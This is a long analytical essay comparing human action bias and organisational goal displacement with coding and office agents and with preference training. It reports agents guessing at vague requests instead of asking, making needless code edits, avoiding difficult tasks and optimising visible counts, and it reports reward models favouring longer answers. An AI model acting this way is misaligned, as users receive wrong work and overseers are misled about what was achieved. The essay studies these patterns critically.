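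Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did. In 27% of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the request had left out something important. Misread vague requests therefore make up about 12% of all the episodes. One developer who asked for pagination wanted numbered pages, but the agent guessed and built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls.

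Logs of complaints don't measure how often such guesses succeed, because a developer who gets the right kind of page has no reason to complain. They also omit mistakes that developers fixed without complaining. About 90% of the recorded episodes wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. But when an agent works unattended, a wrong guess can shape hours of later work before anyone corrects it.

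## Goalkeepers who dive: action bias in people

People also act when waiting or checking would be better. The best-known example is the penalty kick in football, in which a player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper in the way. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper generally has to choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre before the direction of the kick is clear.

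### What the goalkeepers did

For *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues searched television archives for penalties in top leagues and championships around the world. Three judges recorded where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. The researchers dropped 18 kicks that missed the goal and seven on which the judges disagreed too widely, leaving 286 kicks. Directions in the table are from the goalkeeper's point of view.

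| Direction | Kicks | Goalkeepers' choices | Kicks saved after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 32.2% | 49.3% | 14.2% (20 of 141) |
| Centre | 28.7% | 6.3% | 33.3% (6 of 18) |
| Right | 39.2% | 44.4% | 12.6% (16 of 127) |

Goalkeepers who stayed in the centre saved kicks at more than twice the rate of those who dived, yet 93.7% dived. A difference in save rates this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

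The figure of 33.3% makes staying look better than it is, however. When goalkeepers stayed, 10 of the 18 kicks came down the middle, about twice the usual share. They may have read the kicker's intentions, or they may have been lucky. A goalkeeper who always stayed would face the ordinary mix of kicks. Goalkeepers who stayed saved six of those ten central kicks and none of the others, so the expected save rate is:

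0.287 × 0.60 = 17.2%

The same calculation gives 12.3% for always diving left and 10.9% for always diving right, so the advantage of staying is about five percentage points. That estimate depends on ten kicks. If goalkeepers had saved four of the ten instead of six, the advantage would have disappeared.

### Why standing still might feel worse

Bar-Eli and colleagues explain the diving with norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. It holds that a bad outcome feels worse when a better one is easy to imagine, and that imagining a better one is easier when the cause was unusual. Doing nothing is usually the norm. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, one investor lost out on $1,200 by switching shares and another by keeping the shares he had. Most people thought the one who switched would feel more regret.

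The norm for goalkeepers is to dive, so one who dives the wrong way can tell himself that he did what almost everyone does and was unlucky. If he stands still and the ball goes into the corner, he seems not to have tried.

To test this, the researchers surveyed 32 of the top goalkeepers in Israel. Of these, 25 said diving was more normal than staying, and seven said the opposite. The goalkeepers also rated how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after each of the three choices, but 17 gave all three the same rating. Of the other 15, eleven would feel worse after staying and four after diving. If goalkeepers were equally likely to lean either way, a result at least this favourable to the theory would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence that goalkeepers feel worse after standing still is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they dive.

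Goalkeepers may also be wrong about where penalties go. In *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?*, Azar and Bar-Eli (2010) surveyed 21 leading Israeli goalkeepers, who on average expected only 10.4% of kicks to go to the centre. If that were true, staying would save about 6% of kicks and diving to either side about 13%, so even a goalkeeper who didn't mind standing still would dive. However, the questions were about an excellent kicker and an Israeli league, so the estimates may not apply to the 286 kicks in the sample.

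### Kickers can adapt

The main objection to the goalkeeper study comes from game theory. Bar-Eli and colleagues calculated the best choice against the kicks that players actually took, but kickers also respond to goalkeepers. If goalkeepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would aim at the sides, as the researchers pointed out, and staying would soon stop being a good choice.

Azar and Bar-Eli analysed the same 286 kicks as a game. They looked for a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which each player varies his choices unpredictably and neither can do better by changing how often he makes each one. Let α be the probability that the kicker aims left and β the probability that he aims at the centre. From the observed save rates, the goalkeeper's chances of a save are:

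- **Diving left:** 0.296α + 0.098β
- **Staying:** 0.6β
- **Diving right:** 0.254(1 − α − β) + 0.032β

In equilibrium, each choice must save the same share of kicks, since otherwise the goalkeeper would switch to the best one. The solution is α = 0.344 and β = 0.203, and each choice then saves about 12% of kicks. A matching calculation for the kicker shows how often goalkeepers should stay.

| | Equilibrium | Observed |
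|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers who stay in the centre | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Kicks aimed at the centre | 20.3% | 28.7% |

By this standard, goalkeepers should have stayed for about 31 of the 286 kicks, but they stayed for 18. Azar and Bar-Eli found that the equilibrium predicted play better than several alternatives did, such as choosing each direction equally often. They suggest that goalkeepers may have a small action bias.

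*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009), a research paper from the University of Munich, adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and data from two earlier studies. It concludes that goalkeepers are on average very close to their best strategy and that diving is a useful rule of thumb. By contrast, Sentana Lledo (2015), in *The Behaviour of Players in Games with a Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, a student paper at the University of Essex, found that success rates fitted the theory when players could choose only left or right but not when he added further options.

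The equilibrium argument doesn't explain the difference in save rates, because in equilibrium all three rates should be the same. If staying saves more kicks, goalkeepers should do it more often, at least until kickers adjust. So it matters whether the difference appears in new data. Singh and Mukherjee's *Replication* (2026) examined World Cup penalties and, according to van Ours and van Tuijl's *Performing under Pressure* (2026), found statistically similar chances of a save from diving and staying, and therefore no action bias. FORRT's catalogue of replications, however, records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*. Goalkeepers stay so rarely that even a fairly large difference could escape detection, so the World Cup result doesn't rule out a modest bias. But the evidence no longer supports the idea that elite goalkeepers make a large and obvious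 mistake.

A goalkeeper may also care about more than saves. Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers* argues that players behave quite rationally if they are trying to minimise blame. On this account, diving could be the right choice for the goalkeeper even if the team concedes more goals, as long as spectators and coaches blame him more for standing still.

### Visible improvements and excuses to be busy

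In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) argue that people like to act, often for good reasons, and that this preference becomes a bias when they carry it over to situations where those reasons don't apply. In hypothetical survey questions, people chose which of two environmental sites to help. They preferred improving one site to preventing the other from deteriorating, although the framing made this distinction arbitrary.

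Both choices in that survey were actions, so the survey doesn't show a preference for doing something over doing nothing. Patt and Zeckhauser's explanation is that people like to affect outcomes when there are gains. This is closer to a preference for visible output, because people can see an improvement but not a decline that was prevented.

Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*, studied inactivity more directly. Students with a 15-minute wait between two questionnaires could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant place to hand it in and then come back. They received a sweet at either place. Most students stayed nearby when both places offered the same sweet, but most walked when the sweets differed. People who had been busy reported feeling happier than those who had been idle, even when the researchers had given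 them no choice. The students apparently disliked having nothing to do but wanted a reason to walk, and the different sweet gave them one.

### When people prefer not to act

In other situations people are biased toward inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. It can make someone refuse a vaccine with a small risk even if the disease is more dangerous. Ritov and Baron found in 1990 that uncertainty about a vaccine's risk increased this reluctance.

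Norm theory predicts whether people will be biased toward action or inaction. When doing nothing is normal, as with an optional vaccine, people regret harmful actions more and tend to hold back. They regret inaction more when their role calls for action. In 1994, Ritov and Baron found that when people expected action, they judged a bad outcome worse if it followed a failure to act.

Recent events can also change what seems normal. Bar-Eli and colleagues cite experiments by Zeelenberg and others in which people thought it more normal for a football coach to change the team after a heavy defeat and to leave it alone after a win. They conjecture that governments and central banks are similarly tempted to "do something" when the economy is doing badly.

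### Omission bias in language models

Tests of moral judgement have mostly found that language models lean towards inaction. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to models and 285 Americans. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best overall result, the models usually endorsed inaction, more often than people did. A second study with 490 people found the same bias, and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change their advice about the same action. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more realistic situations.

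Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, used 218 pairs of dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular outcome. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend can kill it humanely but is waiting for the driver's approval, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" both times counts as omission bias, because it means never intervening, and answering "yes" both times counts as action bias.

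| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that answered at random would show each bias in 25% of pairs, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either figure alone. On average, the models showed omission bias in 30% of pairs and action bias in 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash instead showed more action bias than omission bias. In each of the three families of open models, the larger model showed less omission bias.

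These figures probably overstate how common the bias is. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed, and in a random sample from the larger pool the average was 17%. The wording is also a problem, because inaction always corresponds to "no" in these pairs. A model that merely favours the word "no", as most models in the earlier study did, would get the same score as one that prefers not to intervene. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' moral judgements.

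The models in the main test had to answer without reasoning. When Lee and colleagues let them reason step by step, or made them state a moral principle first, omission bias fell on average and consistent answers became more common, but action bias also rose. Two other prompts, which asked for a tentative answer before further reflection, increased omission bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model whose tentative answer is inaction may then use its reasoning to justify that answer.

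### What carries over to agents

Models that advise against intervening in a dilemma may still act too readily as agents. The needless edits in FixedBench came mostly from models other than the ones that gave such advice, but norm theory suggests that one model could do both, because leaving things alone is a normal answer to a moral dilemma while changing the code is the normal response to a bug report. If this is right, describing the agent's job as protecting a working program from unnecessary changes should reduce needless edits, even without telling it to leave the code alone.

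The explanation based on feelings is harder to apply to models. A goalkeeper may dive because he expects to regret standing still, but a model needn't feel regret to behave in the same way. Training would favour action if the people or programs that evaluate the model's responses gave a lower score to a failure after inaction than to an equally bad failure after an attempt. Researchers could test this explanation by showing evaluators pairs of runs that ended equally badly, one in which the agent tried something and one in which it held back. Equal scores would count against it.

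A model might also pick up the pattern from human writing before anyone evaluates it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a two-step experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on cognitive biases, and they trace the biases mainly to pretraining.

Dislike of idleness does not describe at least some agents well. Most of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents wrote nothing when they had no task, whereas people might have looked for an excuse to do something.

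Another difference is that a goalkeeper has almost no time to learn where the ball is going, so he can only choose between moving and staying, whereas a coding agent can usually run the program before it edits anything. The game-theory objection depends on kickers changing their aim when goalkeepers change their habits. It has no counterpart in FixedBench, because a bug that somebody has already fixed stays fixed however often agents leave the code alone.

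## Organisations that reward what can be counted

If goalkeepers dive because coaches and spectators blame them for standing still, the bias comes partly from the people who judge them. Organisations turn such judgements into rules, targets, pay and promotion. When an organisation's goals are vague, managers often can't tell whether an employee's work achieves anything, but they can see whether the employee followed the procedure or finished the report. Employees then tend to shift their effort from the goal to whatever managers can see.

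### How a means becomes an end

The sociologist Robert Merton described one form of this shift, goal displacement, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them with secure careers for doing so. Over time, the officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them to unforeseen cases, even when this defeats the rules' purpose.

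Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for US citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. Nobody here produced needless work, but an official can always prove that he applied a rule and has to defend his judgement if he makes an exception.

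*Management and the activity trap* (Odiorne, 1974) named a version of this problem in which people start with a clear objective but become so absorbed in the work of reaching it that they forget the objective. To take an invented example, a training department might start by teaching skills that staff lack, set a target for the number of courses, and end up running courses just to meet the target.

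Odiorne was a leading advocate of management by objectives, in which managers and their staff agree in advance on the results they want. *Management by Objectives A Critique* argues that his version had a similar weakness. Odiorne assumed that rewards and punishments motivate people, so his version emphasised what managers could measure and gave only token attention to the rest. As the targets rose, each job became narrower and faster. The critique argues that the approach of the management writer Peter Drucker is better, because he wanted managers to receive the figures themselves and use them to correct their own work.

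Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) puts more of the blame on the people who set the rewards. The causes he lists include a fascination with objective criteria and too much emphasis on highly visible behaviour. In one of his cases, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, but the clerks often couldn't tell from a doctor's statement which of two operations the patient had had. They could have written to the doctor to ask, but new clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. It judged accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques, and overpaid customers seldom complained.

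These clerks closely resemble an agent that guesses instead of asking a clarifying question. They knew what information was missing and who had it, but asking would have counted against them and a wrong guess in the customer's favour would not have.

Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) helps to predict where such problems will occur. Wilson distinguishes an agency's outputs, which are what its staff do each day, from its outcomes, which are what changes in the world as a result. Managers may be able to observe both, one or neither:

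| | Managers can see the outcomes | Managers can't see the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers can't see the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school or a police force |

In peacetime, officers can inspect equipment, drills and paperwork, but they cannot observe whether the army would win a war, so they manage by procedure. In wartime they can no longer watch every soldier, but they can see who holds the hill. The army moves from one type to the other, with much the same people, because its officers can observe different things.

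Managing by procedure is often reasonable when nobody can see the outcome, since well-maintained equipment probably helps win wars. It becomes goal displacement when officers neglect something important because an inspection wouldn't reveal it.

### Why paying for one task can ruin another

Economists have derived a similar result without assuming that anyone forgets the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over tying teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests covered. In 1989, school authorities in South Carolina caught a geography teacher going further by giving her students answers to the state's basic skills tests.

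In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, *t*₁, and an unmeasured one, *t*₂. The employer offers a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. The measurement may contain random error, but on average it equals *t*₁. The worker's cost, *C*, depends only on total effort, so neither task is more tiring than the other. Apart from an allowance for risk, which doesn't depend on how the worker divides the effort, the worker maximises:

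fixed wage + α*t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Suppose the worker moves one unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Total effort stays the same, so its cost does too, but the wage rises by α. If α is above zero, however small, the worker can keep gaining from such moves until *t*₂ is zero.

Workers who get no bonus earn the same however they divide their effort, so they have no reason not to divide it as the employer asks. Flat pay therefore works if workers are willing to put in some effort without a bonus, perhaps because the job interests them.

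For example, suppose a worker willingly supplies 8 units of effort, and any further effort costs the worker ½ × (total effort − 8)². The employer gains 10√*t*₁ + 10√*t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the effort spent on each task, so each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. A worker offered a bonus of α per unit adds effort until one more unit costs as much as the bonus, at a total of 8 + α.

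| Bonus per unit | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Employer's gain before wages | Gain minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |

A bonus of 2 raises total effort by a quarter, but the employer's gain falls by about a fifth. The bonus would have to double the worker's effort, all of it on one task, to restore the original gain of 40. The best positive bonus in this example is about 1.6, which leaves 29.7 after the cost of effort, well below the 40 from flat pay. An employer who saw only measured output rise from 4 to 10 would conclude that the bonus was a success.

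The result is this extreme because the model assumes that both tasks draw on the same reserve of energy. If they drew on separate reserves, a bonus for one wouldn't reduce effort on the other. A teacher who loves discussing books might keep doing so despite a bonus for test scores. And if the worker would do nothing on flat pay, even a badly aimed bonus could be an improvement. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that a bonus for one activity becomes less desirable as competing activities become harder to measure.

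Instead of using flat pay, employers can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention. They can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, and pay a bonus only to the first. The bonus then can't draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks, because the worker who receives it doesn't do them.

Some employment patterns fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies tend to use their own sales staff, instead of independent representatives, when parts of a salesperson's performance are hard to measure. The model can also explain why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage. These patterns also fit other explanations, such as a staff reporter's preference for a steady income.

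### Doctors who chose easier patients

People may also choose work that is quick to finish even when they get no bonus for it. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) studied how doctors chose patients in the emergency department of a large hospital on the US East Coast, using records of more than 90,000 visits over two years. A nurse assessed each new patient and added them to an electronic queue, and doctors picked their next patient from it. The records included times, so the researchers could reconstruct who was waiting whenever a doctor made a choice and how many patients that doctor was already treating, which was 4.3 on average.

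The researchers classed patients with less severe conditions, 18% of the total, as easy. For each additional patient already under a doctor's care, the odds that the doctor chose an easy patient rose by 18%. If the chance started at 18%, one additional patient would raise it to about 21%, and four would raise it to about 30%. Patients arrive at random, so easy ones are unlikely to have been waiting more often when doctors were busy.

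Choosing easy patients made doctors look productive in the short term. The researchers estimated that a doctor with an average workload spent about 46% less time on an easy patient than on a difficult one. This advantage shrank as workload grew and would disappear at about 14 patients, far more than most doctors had. Doctors who tended more strongly to choose easy patients also had less variable treatment times.

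To study long-term performance, KC and colleagues split the doctors into two halves by how strongly they turned to easy patients when busy. After adjustment for case difficulty, doctors in the half with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient, or about 11 minutes on the average visit of 3.2 hours. They also generated 0.291 fewer relative value units per patient, against an average of 5.15. These units measure the work a case involves, and US insurers base payments on them, so a desire to earn the hospital more money does not obviously explain the doctors' choices.

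The published version of *Task Selection and Workload* (2020) used six years of data and revised the draft's account of short-term performance. Choosing easier patients seemed to increase the number treated in a shift, but it was associated with lower throughput once the researchers adjusted for the complexity of the cases. A hospital that only counted patients would therefore have seen an improvement even though its output, weighted by difficulty, had declined. The effect on choice may also be smaller than the draft suggested, since Fast Company reports an 8% higher chance of choosing an easier case for each additional patient.

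KC and colleagues suggest that doctors who avoid difficult cases miss chances to learn, and in the published version, treatment times improved less among doctors who did more easy work. But the researchers did not assign doctors to favour easy or difficult patients. A doctor who is already slow with complicated cases has more reason to avoid them, so slowness may cause the choice as well as result from it. The long-term comparison is also between two groups of doctors over the same period, so it is weak evidence about how any one doctor changed.

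The study's evidence about motives is much weaker than its evidence about choices. In a laboratory experiment in the 2017 draft, 232 people copied text from a sideways picture, and half of them also had to count words in a song. Everyone then chose between versions of a word game described as easy and difficult. In the busier group, 85.6% chose the easy version, compared with 61.2% of the others. Fast Company reports 76% and 64% for what seems to be the published experiment. The draft attributed the effect of workload to the good feeling of finishing something and found no support for a sense of progress, whereas the published version attributed it to fatigue and a sense of progress. Even in the draft, the good feeling accounted for only about an eighth of the effect.

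Another reason to give the laboratory results little weight is that Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, ran that part of the study, and other researchers have alleged that data in some of her other papers were fraudulent. She denies the allegations. Her three co-authors report on Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record the origin of their data, that they never had the raw laboratory data. They also report that she had no part in collecting the hospital data, so this problem doesn't affect the findings about doctors.

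A separate study of 62 emergency doctors and nearly 300,000 patients, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, supports those findings. Towards the end of their shifts, the doctors tended to see younger, healthier patients with simpler complaints, such as a wound or a cough. Their preference for certain patients disappeared when only one doctor was on duty, presumably because no colleague was there to see the others.

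Choosing an easy patient can also be good practice. If one patient needs 20 minutes and another needs two hours, treating the shorter case first means the second patient waits 20 minutes instead of two hours. KC and colleagues note that treating shorter cases first is standard advice for reducing waiting times. According to the Kenan Institute's *Task Selection and Workload in the ER*, the study looked at how doctors chose among non-urgent patients, so the results don't mean that busy doctors left the most urgent cases waiting. A doctor near the end of a shift may also have good reason to prefer a patient whose treatment won't require a handover.

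Postponing difficult work does harm when the work stays undone or suffers from the delay. *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes a study by Christian Peters and Bart Dierynck in which putting off difficult auditing tasks could make the eventual work worse. KC and colleagues propose splitting hard tasks into parts that each have a clear finish. People would then get the satisfaction of completing something while still working on the hard task, provided that someone checks whether the parts together complete it.

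### Finding out what you want by acting

Much of this criticism assumes that an organisation already has a goal and that activity can distract it from that goal. In *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971), the organisation theorist James March argued that people and organisations often don't know what they want until they have tried something. If they act only on the goals they already have, they have little chance of finding better ones. March therefore recommended treating goals as hypotheses and sometimes doing things without a good reason. He called this playfulness, which he defined as a deliberate, temporary relaxation of the normal rules.

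On this view, a team with an unclear brief might do better to build something than to spend a month defining its objective. The first attempt may reveal a preference that no interview would, just as a user may recognise the right draft without being able to describe it beforehand.

Cohen, March and Olsen developed a related idea in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They wrote about organisations with unclear preferences, poorly understood methods and members who come and go. Universities were their main example. They argued that people in these organisations more often discover their preferences by acting than act on preferences they already have. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for decisions arrive more or less independently, so a solution may exist before anyone has found a problem for it.

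They simulated this process with ten decision-makers, ten decisions and twenty problems over twenty periods. An organisation could work on the problems attached to a decision until it solved them, decide before any problem had become attached, or decide after the problems had moved elsewhere. The last two were common under most conditions, so the simulated organisations made many decisions that solved no problems. The model supports March's claim that organisations can function without clear goals, but it also shows how they can look decisive while their problems remain.

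The psychologist Karl Weick gave a more optimistic example in his work on sensemaking, which is how people interpret events, often after they have acted. A group of soldiers lost in the Alps during a snowstorm expected to die until one of them found a map in his pocket. The map calmed them and they used it to find their way back, but it turned out to be a map of the Pyrenees. Weick concluded that a poor plan can be useful if it gets people moving, because moving gives them information they would not get by waiting.

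The story reached Weick through a poem by Miroslav Holub, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. It also has a selection problem, since soldiers who died following a wrong map could not have reported what happened. The soldiers who did return must have compared the map with the ground and trusted the ground when the two differed.

Acting before the goal is clear therefore works only if someone looks at the results and changes course. Suppose each of ten possible projects has an independent 20% chance of meeting a real need. An organisation that tries one, checks whether it worked and moves on if it didn't has an 89% chance of at least one success within ten attempts. An organisation that repeats the first project ten times still has a 20% chance, although both have completed ten projects. The results also have to arrive before the money runs out, and the person who sees them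 needs the authority to stop the project.

Drucker's use of performance figures meets this condition if the manager can change the work in response. The insurance clerks were worse off because overpaid customers stayed silent, and the clerks saw nothing else that would have revealed their errors. The agents on the simulated island could see whether a dropped rock produced new cubes, so they learned from undirected activity. The agents that sent the kindness emails could have learned from the replies, but they were counting messages sent.

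### Agents without careers

People who use agents face Wilson's problem. A manager can see that an agent has written a market analysis, but learns much later, if ever, whether it improved a decision. Spreadsheets in the AI Village were also easy to inspect, and people who supply preference labels usually compare responses without seeing what either would have led to. A programming task with good tests resembles the work of a production agency, because both the work and at least part of the outcome are visible. The organisational theories therefore predict that agents will drift more on open-ended office work than on well-tested software.

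An agent with a limited number of steps also faces a trade-off like the one in multitask theory. It can't use the same step for both writing and reading or asking, so scoring only the writing could lead it to read and ask less. But no one pays an agent during a run, and it may have no stake in the score. The comparison fits training better, because scores there change what a model does later.

Careers are central to Merton's account but have no obvious equivalent for a Village agent. His officials follow rules partly because they want promotion, a pension and the respect of their colleagues, none of which an agent gains by writing a procedure. The agent may imitate people who had such reasons, since it learned from their writing, but then changing its own prospects shouldn't affect its behaviour. A test of this would be hard to interpret, because a promise of promotion might still change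 the agent's behaviour if the model had learned how employees respond to one.

People may also choose easy work because they are tired, but fatigue isn't necessary. Cursor's coding agents, which chose tasks from a shared list much as the doctors chose from a shared queue, also avoided the difficult ones, although they weren't working shifts or trying to impress colleagues.

Researchers could test how far the resemblance goes by giving an agent a queue of easy and difficult tasks and varying the number of unfinished jobs it already has, while keeping its context the same length. If the agent chose easy tasks more often as the number of unfinished jobs rose, workload would affect its choices even without fatigue. If its choices didn't change, the doctors' response to pressure would be a poor model for what the agents at Cursor did.

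## How training and instructions reward output

If post-training scores reward finished products more than questions and checks, agents could neglect information gathering, much as workers in multitask theory neglect tasks that don't count towards their bonus. This explanation holds only if the scores do reward output more and training on them makes models produce more of it. There is much more evidence for the first condition than for the second.

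### Raters who see only the next reply

A rater usually produces preference labels by reading a conversation and ranking several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this is why models rarely ask clarifying questions. The rater can't see what a question would have led to, while a direct answer looks complete even if it is based on a guess.

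Consider again the request with two readings, where A has a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.4, the right product is worth 100 and a question costs 5. Suppose that raters score each reply by what it delivers:

| Reply | Average score for the reply alone | Average score for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The product for reading A | 60 | 60 |
| A clarifying question | 0 | 95 |

Judging only the next reply reverses the ranking. The gap may be wider in practice, because a rater who didn't write the request can't tell how the user meant it and may give the product the highest score.

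Showing raters the outcome doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If each rater simply picks the better reply, those who meant A choose the product (100 against 95) and those who meant B choose the question (95 against 0), so 60% of the labels still favour the product. Developers use such labels to train a reward model, which then scores responses during further training. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains:

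probability that reply 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score 1 − score 2))

For a probability of 0.6, the product's score must be higher than the question's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The formula does not reflect that a question loses the first group 5 points and gains the second group 95.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this by averaging results over users. They first taught three small models to ask clarifying questions about short factual queries, then sampled six questions per query and ranked them in two ways. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. For the other, simulated users with different intentions answered each question, a second model replied, and the researchers counted how many users got the answer they expected. The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones after training on each ranking, on a scale from 0 to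 100.

| Model | Before preference training | Single-turn ranking | Outcome ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Single-turn preferences were evidently poor at identifying useful questions. But every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the experiment doesn't test whether raters prefer an answer over a question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the explanation is still speculation.

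They also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Training on outcomes made Llama 2 ask a question on 56% of queries, up from 12%, and raised its score from 21.3 to 24.3. However, its choices matched human judgements of which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two ways of judging replies rank them in opposite orders. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a complete program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked what the user wanted. A model that judged immediate helpfulness rated the program higher, although the program was wrong, while a score based on simulated later turns was much higher for the question. This is direct evidence that the two kinds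 of judgement can disagree, but it is one example and the judge was not a person.

### One model before and after preference training

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) trained one model, Mistral 7B, first on demonstrations and then on preferences, and tested it before and after the preference training. They took real conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, had the model write the supporter's next message, and compared it with the one the supporter had written. The table shows how often messages contained each kind of remark.

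| Kind of remark | People | After demonstrations | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement, such as "I see" | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

As preference training continued, the model's agreement with people about when to make each kind of remark, such as a clarifying or follow-up question, fell clearly and steadily. Training on demonstrations had no clear effect on this agreement. Preference training did not make clarifying questions rarer, and the fall in follow-up questions is within the margin of error.

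Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Two training methods made these remarks less frequent, by an average of 7.0% and 12.1%, and lowered the models' agreement with people about when to make them by around 40%. So preference training seems to have harmed the models' judgement about when to ask much more than it reduced how often they asked.

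One possible reason is that preferred responses in the preference data contain questions less often than rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, the data set used for Mistral, the rates were 13.8% and 18.4%. The labels are synthetic, so the gap is not evidence of what human raters prefer. The count also includes every kind of question, even polite offers of more help.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a later study of conversations between people and language models, found that people were three times as likely as models to clarify something. That comparison is weaker evidence about training, because the person is the one who knows what the request means and may have to correct the model.

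Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, also suspect that rewards discourage models from asking questions. They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when asked to answer, they typically did so in more than 95% of cases, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time.

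The gap is striking but probably overstates how well the models could detect ambiguity, because many of them also labeled clear questions ambiguous. The prompt also included an instruction to answer, which the models may simply have followed. Su and Cardie did not train any model, so their reward-based explanation is an inference.

### Longer answers and longer checklists

Length is another visible feature that preference training can reward. Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 that such training makes responses longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites their work as evidence that preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer than rejected ones. A reward model can therefore learn to give longer responses higher scores.

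Newer reward models still give longer responses higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and reward of about 0.27 to 0.37 on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, even though developers had trained some of the models to have no length bias. A correlation of 0.37 means length accounts for about 14% of the variation in how responses rank. Longer responses may deserve some of this advantage, since they can contain more of what the user needs. The researchers tried to remove the bias by adjusting the models' internal activity, but this raised one model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

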